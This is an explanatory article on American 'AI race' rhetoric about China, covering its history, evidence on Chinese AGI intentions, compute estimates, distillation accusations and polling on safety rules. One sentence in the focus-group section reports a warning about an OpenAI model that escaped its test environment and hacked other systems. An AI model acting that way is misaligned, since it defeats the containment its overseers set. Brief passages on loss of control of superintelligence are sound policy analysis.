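# Race Rhetoric About AI and China: Whether It Raises the Risk of Conflict and Why AI Companies Use It

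## What AI companies say about China, and what critics fear

The United States and China have the world's two strongest AI industries. Many American executives, investors and officials describe AI development as a race between the two countries that the United States must not lose. Some run frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models. Others sell chips, data or military software, or invest in the firms that do. They have used the argument to support different policies, including limits on chip sales to China, larger defence budgets, faster construction of data centres and lighter regulation at home.

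Critics think race rhetoric gives developers and governments a reason to rush past safety problems and persuades Beijing that Washington means to dominate it, which makes sabotage or war more likely. Defenders reply that the Chinese government does want to lead in AI, and that warning about the threat helps keep a powerful technology in the hands of democracies.

### Competition, race and war

People use the word "race" for several different claims. The mildest is that American and Chinese companies and researchers are competing to build better models, sell them and hire the people who make them. This competition has no set end, and both sides can gain from it. OpenAI (2025) made this kind of claim in March 2025 when it wrote to the White House that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", which anyone can test by comparing models.

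Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one side wins and the other loses. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July 2025, uses the best-known American example, saying that the United States and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race". The finish line in the space race was the Moon. Some people make the stronger claim that the AI race has a definite finish line too. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They suppose that the first country to get there would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting dominance over all rivals.

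Escalatory rhetoric adds high stakes or open hostility to the race. On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. Scale AI supplies data to AI labs and works for the Department of Defense. The advertisement's message was that "America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). In the accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, Wang wrote of a "technological arms race" and of driving the country "toward victory". The letter's five recommendations were milder, and none involved fighting. Wang wanted the government to increase and redirect its AI spending, train workers, organize federal data, produce cheap energy, and test frontier models without stifling innovation.

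A single document can contain all of this, so it is safer to classify individual statements than the people or companies making them. Immediately after the sentence about the narrowing lead, for example, OpenAI asked the government to ensure that American-led AI "prevails over CCP-led AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI has no finish line. They describe military AI as a steady accumulation of capabilities, and say that rivals soon copy each advance through published research, spying or distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They point to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. If there is no finish line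 and leads are this short, a country could secure a lasting win only by conquering its competitor, by destroying its competitor's ability to do AI research and then watching it indefinitely, or by threatening it with annihilation.

The main exception that Arbel and Tokson consider is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and its owner's lead compounds. They doubt that such a lead would last, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks. But they accept that exponential returns would change their conclusion. This is an honest disagreement about how the technology will develop, and people who expect fast compounding have a reason unrelated to hostility to China for believing in a finish line.

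The word "existential" is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to the survival of a nation or of humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was writing about nations when he said in a 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake", a line quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Arbel and Tokson, however, list human extinction among the possible consequences of racing to superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. Someone who most fears that China will build superintelligence first will want to speed up, while someone who most fears that nobody will be able to control it will want to slow down. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, compared these dangers in a passage on military AI that Arbel and Tokson quote, asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where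 alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.

### How the phrase spread

American talk of an AI race with China grew rapidly in 2017. On 20 July, China's State Council (its cabinet) released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted to build China's "first-mover advantage" in it. The council aimed for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It tied these goals to national security, economic growth and care for an ageing population. It also admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and promised to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable".

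In Washington, the dates made the strongest impression. That November Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a security conference, "By 2020 they will have caught up." He said the Chinese would be better than the Americans by 2025 and would dominate the industry by 2030. Schmidt's forecasts used the same three dates as the State Council's goals. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, includes his remarks in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of such statements. In the same year the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". By 2019 that view was commonplace in the world's capitals, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

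Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt. Its 2021 *Final Report* did more than any earlier document to make race framing official. It warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade, and advised staying at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work added that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans".

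Yet the commissioners rejected the comparison that the White House adopted four years later. "The race for AI supremacy is not like the space race to the moon," they wrote. They urged the government to open talks with competitors about how AI affects stability in a crisis, and to seek Russian and Chinese commitments that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Schmidt and Work wanted to "race together with partners" towards things like vaccines. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, because it shows that the same people can believe America must win and still propose measures that make war less likely.

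Under President Biden, the goal of the race became more definite. In October 2022 his administration introduced broad export controls, which limited foreign sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. They were meant to restrict China's compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. After that, according to Transformer, the belief spread among officials and their advisers that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage. On those assumptions, restricting chips was the obvious way to stop China. This account comes from the critics' side and draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has warned about race rhetoric since 2017. But Axios journalists noticed the same preoccupation, writing in January 2025 that every background conversation with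 Biden's senior aides "came back to China".

The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but changed what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", a goal about market share. The Action Plan of July 2025 fits this view. It opens, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The government's web page about the plan, *AI Action Plan*, repeats this opening almost word for word, but replaces "military benefits" with "security benefits" and adds that "our Nation will win".

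The White House called the plan a "roadmap to victory" at the end of its introduction, which is the part critics mostly quote. The plan also has sections on making AI systems easier to understand and control, on testing them, and on the national security risks of frontier models. The White House evidently saw no contradiction between these and the race.

### The first full warning

Critics began to worry about this language soon after it appeared. In November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan came out, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which they presented at an AI ethics conference the next year (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). They granted that the rhetoric reflected real shifts, with research groups competing for a small pool of talented people and states such as China announcing ambitions to lead the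 world. Their contribution was to examine the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. They warned that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely. The paper also considers what researchers could do about these risks and sketches other ways of describing the development of powerful AI that might encourage countries to work together.

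An AI race and the rhetoric about one can each exist without the other. Two companies that fear each other may skip safety tests even if no politician has ever called their rivalry a race. A government may also spend heavily on military AI because it believes it is in a race that its supposed opponent has not entered. Critics who say the rhetoric is dangerous therefore have to show that governments or companies acted differently because of how people described the competition, and not only that the rivalry itself is dangerous. The rhetoric tends to be loudest when the rivalry is already intense, which makes its separate effect difficult to show.

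Later critics have mainly argued that the race framing is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, published an anthology on the subject, with contributors including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they hold that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can bring about what it describes. A defender could reply that if Beijing would be racing whatever Americans said, the rhetoric isn't causing the race.

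### From words to war

Critics describe a chain of causes that begins with race rhetoric shaping American policy. Officials who believe the country is in a race it could lose will tend to see safety rules as a handicap and restrictions on China as self-defence. Arbel and Tokson treat the idea of a race as central to the Trump administration's shift toward deregulation. This link is weak if the administration would have cut the same rules anyway, out of a general dislike of regulation or a hope for economic growth.

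American policy and words then shape Beijing's response. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. It matters whether Beijing is responding to the policy or the words, because if Chinese leaders care about the chips they cannot buy and ignore the speeches, milder speeches would change little. Whatever its cause, their response gives American speakers new evidence of a race, so the cycle can sustain itself.

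Finally, rivalry raises the risk of unsafe AI, sabotage or war. Developers in a hurry test less. Armed forces hand decisions to AI systems because machines react faster than people. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may consider a preventive attack, to stop the rival before it becomes stronger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this danger follows from the assumptions behind the race itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive, then each state has reason to race but also reason to stop the other by force before it finishes. The paper also warns that such a race could lead to loss of control of the superintelligence and undermine liberal democracy.

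If race framing persuades American legislators to drop a safety rule, American models may become less safe even if China does not respond. Sabotage and war would require a Chinese response, or at least an American fear of one, so the argument that race framing makes them more likely has more steps and is less certain.

"Conflict" here means, in increasing order of severity, cyber sabotage, such as breaking into a lab's computers to corrupt a model during training; physical sabotage of data centres or chip factories; military strikes on them; and a war between the United States and China that could become nuclear. The term excludes espionage, export controls and trade disputes, though any of them might lead to conflict. AI is also connected to the much older dispute over Taiwan, where, as Schmidt and Work pointed out in 2021, a single plant 110 miles across the water from China produced the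 vast majority of the most advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and so make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into fighting. On that view, an AI race could contribute to a war that is not about AI.

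## Whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence

The advice to beat China to superintelligence makes most sense if China is trying to build it first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two Cambridge researchers who warned about race rhetoric in 2017, thinks it is not. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this conclusion. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, had argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification.

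The claim that China is racing the United States in AI can mean three things. The first is that Chinese companies build models good enough to win users from American competitors. This is plainly true, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept it. The second is that China seeks to lead in AI. The State Council announced this goal in its 2017 plan, so the claim is well supported, though leadership could mean anything from patents to exports. The third is that China seeks a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence. That would require Chinese leaders to think such a system is possible, want it before anyone else and intend to dominate other countries with it. Only this third claim is seriously in doubt, but people often present evidence for the first two as if it proved the third.

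### What Beijing has planned

China's own plans are the best evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ Initiative is the government's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, and according to Transformer it never refers to AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to get existing industries to use a technology, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but it commits the government only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", not to any particular approach. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less grand than the English term and suggests a tool with many uses.

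Officials write about AI in the same practical way. In the *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning body compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which any country "won". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also reported no sign of a large state project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Their article is from 2025, and opinions about AGI can change a lot in a year, but the cautious line in the Five-Year Plan suggests that official policy had not changed much by March 2026.

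Beijing has not concentrated the country's compute in one programme either, a step Transformer calls necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI. This is better evidence than the documents, because a government would leave a secret programme out of its published plans but would have more trouble hiding the buildings, power lines and cooling towers.

But Washington has not centralised its compute either, which weakens this argument. In the United States, private companies are trying to build AGI, so anyone who looked only for a government project would conclude that the country was not racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that American policy has been inconsistent, since the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese companies might still be racing,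 as American ones are, even without a state project.

### What the labs and the armed forces want

Several Chinese executives want to build AGI, including the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Alibaba, according to Transformer. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI would be only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. It would be inconsistent to treat Sam Altman's talk of AGI as a statement of intent but dismiss Wu's as marketing.

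Chinese researchers disagree, however, about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that adding compute to language models will be enough. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world. People who hold that view have less reason to invest everything in giant data centres.

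American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese companies. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would together spend about $764 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. The gap in private AI investment in 2025 was proportionally wider, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but these figures exaggerate the difference in total spending because they leave out Chinese government funds. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites, for example, an investment of one trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) announced by the state-owned Bank of China.

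It is less clear whether China spends less by choice or necessity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale and AGI would not make sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, China's focus on adoption is partly a response to these shortages, and Chinese labs with more chips might behave more like American ones.

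In a sign of larger ambitions, DeepSeek is planning a data centre of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg. Part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that Bloomberg's report relies on people familiar with the project and not on DeepSeek. The state encourages building there through its Eastern Data, Western Compute programme, which moves energy-intensive computing to regions with cheaper electricity. The programme influences where data centres are built but does not make them work on a single model.

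The Chinese armed forces, like the American armed forces, want AI for drones, surveillance and faster command. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the country should speed up its development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. This is good evidence of a military rivalry, and Taiwan has reason to worry about it whatever happens with AGI. But a drone can find its own target without superintelligence, so buying such drones does not show that an army's leaders believe superintelligence is near.

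### Six months behind, with far less compute

China can be close behind the United States in AI even if its leaders are not trying to build superintelligence first, so the quality of Chinese models is weak evidence of the leaders' intentions. Model quality does affect how soon those intentions could matter.

The best Chinese models have for some time been only about six months behind the American ones, according to Hindustan Times. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls, puts the lag at about 6.5 months. The size of the gap also depends on what is measured. Heffernan reports that in March 2026 the top American model scored only 2.7% higher than the top Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Heffernan also reports that American and British government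 testers found Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, well behind the newest American models at hacking. A security agency may therefore see a large gap that someone asking chatbots everyday questions would hardly notice.

The gap in compute is much larger. Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The most detailed recent estimate for a Chinese site comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI sites. They identified the cooling equipment on its roofs from satellite images and used it to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred fan blades in the images suggested which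 buildings were running. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips would be in the racks.

Horinger was running an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, so the total is around 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

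*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. Huawei's main bottleneck at present is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its entire domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

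China has much more compute than Huawei alone can supply. The Institute for Progress estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, counting domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign computers that Chinese companies rent over the internet. Rented machines abroad account for nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips for another fifth, according to Hindustan Times. Combined with Epoch AI's figures, the estimate gives China about four times the compute of Colossus 2. A government set on superintelligence could therefore try to concentrate far more compute than Horinger holds, although chips scattered among many owners and countries cannot easily train one model. Outsiders might also miss some of the effort. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China is using its compute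 without a measure such as requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

The gap may now widen. Hindustan Times expects new American chip controls to hurt China badly over the next year, and Tencent's president has admitted that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow down. But Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200, which Washington had approved for sale, to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. This counts strongly against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence, because a government that expected superintelligence to decide the future within a few years would presumably take every good chip it could get. Beijing seems willing to lose some speed to avoid depending on American suppliers.

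People who think China is about to overtake the United States often point to its electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think this could help it narrow the gap. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry consumes almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that no amount of power makes up for missing chips. Cheap electricity does help China run less efficient chips, but this advantage is small while chips are so scarce. Qian also doubts that talented researchers are flooding home. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

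### Learning from American models

The Institute for Progress also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. According to the institute's analysis, which Heffernan summarises, an advantage that large would normally put American models about 13 months ahead. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, cuts that lead roughly in half, to about the 6.5 months that the institute estimates. It costs a Chinese lab far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

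American companies began publishing details in February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security recounts. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming the three companies Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory lists the models each company targeted and the ways the company disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

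The agencies wrote that such campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, though that would not mean the government directed them. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

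If the accusations are accurate, and the detail makes them hard to dismiss, they show that Chinese labs compete hard and break rules to keep up. They also undermine the idea that Chinese engineers have simply learned to do without compute. But they are weak evidence that the labs are trying to reach superintelligence first. Distillation works best when someone else has already built a better model, so a lab that depends on it will tend to stay a few months behind. The main reason to doubt this is that copying is cheap, so a lab that catches up this way can spend the savings on its own research and might one day pull ahead.

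As of 2026, the Chinese government is probably not seeking a decisive strategic advantage through superintelligence. China's public plans, scattered compute and refusal of American chips are all evidence against it, and the best evidence for it is what a few executives say about their own companies. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can rule it out, though, and the leadership could change its mind quickly.

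### The missile gap

A false claim about a rival can also become true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Between countries, this happens when one government believes its rival is racing and arms or imposes restrictions because of that belief, and the rival then finds that its best response is to start racing.

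Critics of AI rhetoric are sometimes thinking of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviets could have about 500 such missiles by the early 1960s, and Air Force analysts thought the danger was even greater. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

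Satellite photographs then led the intelligence agencies to cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The real number of operational missiles seems to have been about four, and the United States was already ahead. Kennedy had sped up production of the Minuteman and Polaris missiles in the meantime, and the build-up continued after the error came to light. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union began a huge build-up of its own, and by about 1970, roughly a decade after Americans first feared a missile gap, it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

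The false estimates were only one cause of the arms race. Sputnik would have alarmed Americans without them, the armed services wanted missiles anyway, and the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to arm, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Khrushchev's boasts show that a country can help inflate the threat others see in it. Similarly, a Chinese executive's promise to catch up with American labs sooner than Elon Musk expects may be meant for investors, but people in Washington hear it too.

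With AI, the first two steps have partly happened. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to build AGI. If the US government adopted that advice, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to pool their compute, keep their best research secret and treat AGI as a matter of national survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race becomes widely believed. Ó hÉigeartaigh fears the same outcome and writes, in a line quoted by Transformer, that the world should not be lost "on the basis of a fiction."

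Chinese leaders can learn how powerful AI is without hearing it from Americans, which weakens the prophecy argument. They can use the models themselves, and DeepSeek's engineers can explain where the research is heading. If superintelligence begins to look close, Beijing may race for it whatever Americans have said. The argument is strongest for the years before that point, while Chinese leaders still see AI mainly as a way to improve the economy and an American crash programme could change their minds. How they interpret American statements matters a great deal in those years, and so does American chip policy, which gives them a reason to build their own industry regardless of the rhetoric.

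## How the race argument affects American opinion and law

Race rhetoric can weaken safety rules only if it persuades voters or the people who write the rules. Researchers can measure its effect on voters by showing a message about China to some people but not others and comparing their answers. Its effect on legislators is harder to establish because researchers can't observe how the same Senate vote would have gone without the speeches about China.

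### An experiment with four groups

Two political scientists, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, ran an experiment of this kind in 2018 and published it the next year. They describe it in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report on American attitudes to AI. All 2,000 participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning. A control group then went straight to the questions. Everyone else first read one of three further passages, which appear in full in GovAI's *Appendix B*:

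- The nationalism passage described military and industry leaders who wanted much more spending to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior White House official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risks passage warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not control, with accidents that could involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk's view that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
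- The common-humanity passage gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on both the dangers of AI and the good it could do.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

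| Passage | People | Agree: invest more | Disagree: invest more | Agree: cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the passage about the risks of war had a clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%", but the share of people who agreed was only three percentage points lower than in the control group. The 27% seems to describe the drop in the average answer on a scale from 2 (strongly agree) to −2 (strongly disagree), which was about 0.6 in the control group and 0.4 among those who read about war. The passage did not significantly raise support for cooperation. Testing three passages on two statements gave six comparisons, so one of them could have been significant by chance.

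The nationalism passage is the closest to what executives and officials say today, and it did not persuade people. The passage may have been weak. But the control group had also just read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of race framing. It showed only that an explicit call to beat China had no measurable further effect on people who had already read about the race. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and its questions were about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules.

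People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05.

### Wanting the lead and wanting the rules

Recent polls appear to contradict each other. The best evidence that Americans want to win the AI race is RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which reports a survey of 2,000 people that spring. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). About 72% chose 6 or higher, and 37% chose 10. They were about equally concerned about China leading. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win, but it did not ask what people would give up to win it.

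The numbers look lower a year later, though mostly because the question was different. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In that survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

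Pew also asked which country is more advanced. Three times as many people said China (36%) as the United States (12%), although the best American models are about six months ahead. Race rhetoric may not explain this, since Zhang and Dafoe had already found in 2018 that Americans rated China's AI research slightly higher than their own country's. Believing that China is ahead also does not seem to make people want to race. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead (43% against 30%) but much less likely to call American leadership very or extremely important (34% against 54%).

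In two polls, most voters supported AI regulation even if it could make the United States less competitive. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority wanted the rules. A majority in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. Swartz gives no percentages for any of these majorities, so they could be narrow.

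Some people in the 2025 survey must have wanted both the lead and the rules, since a majority supported each. RAND asked how much people value a goal, while Change Research asked which of two goals they would sacrifice, so someone can rate American leadership 9 out of 10 and still put safety first. Many voters may also doubt that safety rules would make the country lose its lead, and so see no sacrifice in choosing them. A politician who quotes only the first kind of poll can truthfully say that Americans want to win, as can a campaigner who quotes only the second and says that they want safety more.

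Several other polls found support for caution, but their sponsors also favour it. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The wording raised support for the careful option by including the aim of keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll that a coalition of actors, musicians and writers paid for.

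A better test of the message itself comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes blocking state AI laws. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, most of them in six states chosen for their elections or AI laws, and showed them unattributed statements by well-known people. David Sacks's statement that the country must do everything to "help our companies win" by removing red tape got 35% agreement and 21% disagreement. It did better than Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, which split participants almost evenly, but worse than Pope Leo XIV's call for AI developers to exercise moral discernment, which got 60% agreement. The appeal to winning therefore has some support, but nearly half of the participants neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

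Focus groups give some idea of who finds the China argument convincing. In July and August 2026 a research firm played messages about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened. They responded strongly to a warning about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that regulation in the United States would leave China unrestrained. Most of those men favoured a binding international agreement, which is not the conclusion lobbyists draw from the same worry.

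In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. This does not support the idea that the Chinese public wants unregulated AI, though the Chinese government can set policy without its citizens' votes.

### The case for giving up rules

The race argument may sway politicians even if it has not turned most voters against regulation. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks it does. His paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a doctrine called the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its adherents believe the country should win first and regulate later, because each month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. Once politicians equate AI leadership with national security, Abiri writes, they have "a nearly irresistible argument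 against meaningful regulation".

The doctrine makes sense only if three assumptions are true, and Abiri rejects all of them. The first is that a lead gained by deregulating will last. The second is that rules slow developers enough to matter. The third is that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of systems that companies have built in a hurry.

On the first point, Abiri relies on how quickly Chinese models have caught up. On the Arena ranking, the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Both gaps narrowed despite America's large advantage in compute. The MMLU figure probably exaggerates the convergence, because scores bunch together when several models approach the top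 of a test, but Chinese labs have stayed close. However, a short lead can also be a reason to hurry, because a rule that delays every American release by six months would eliminate a six-month lead. Whether that would be a disaster depends on how much a country can do in six months, and people who expect AI to start improving itself quickly will answer very differently from Abiri.

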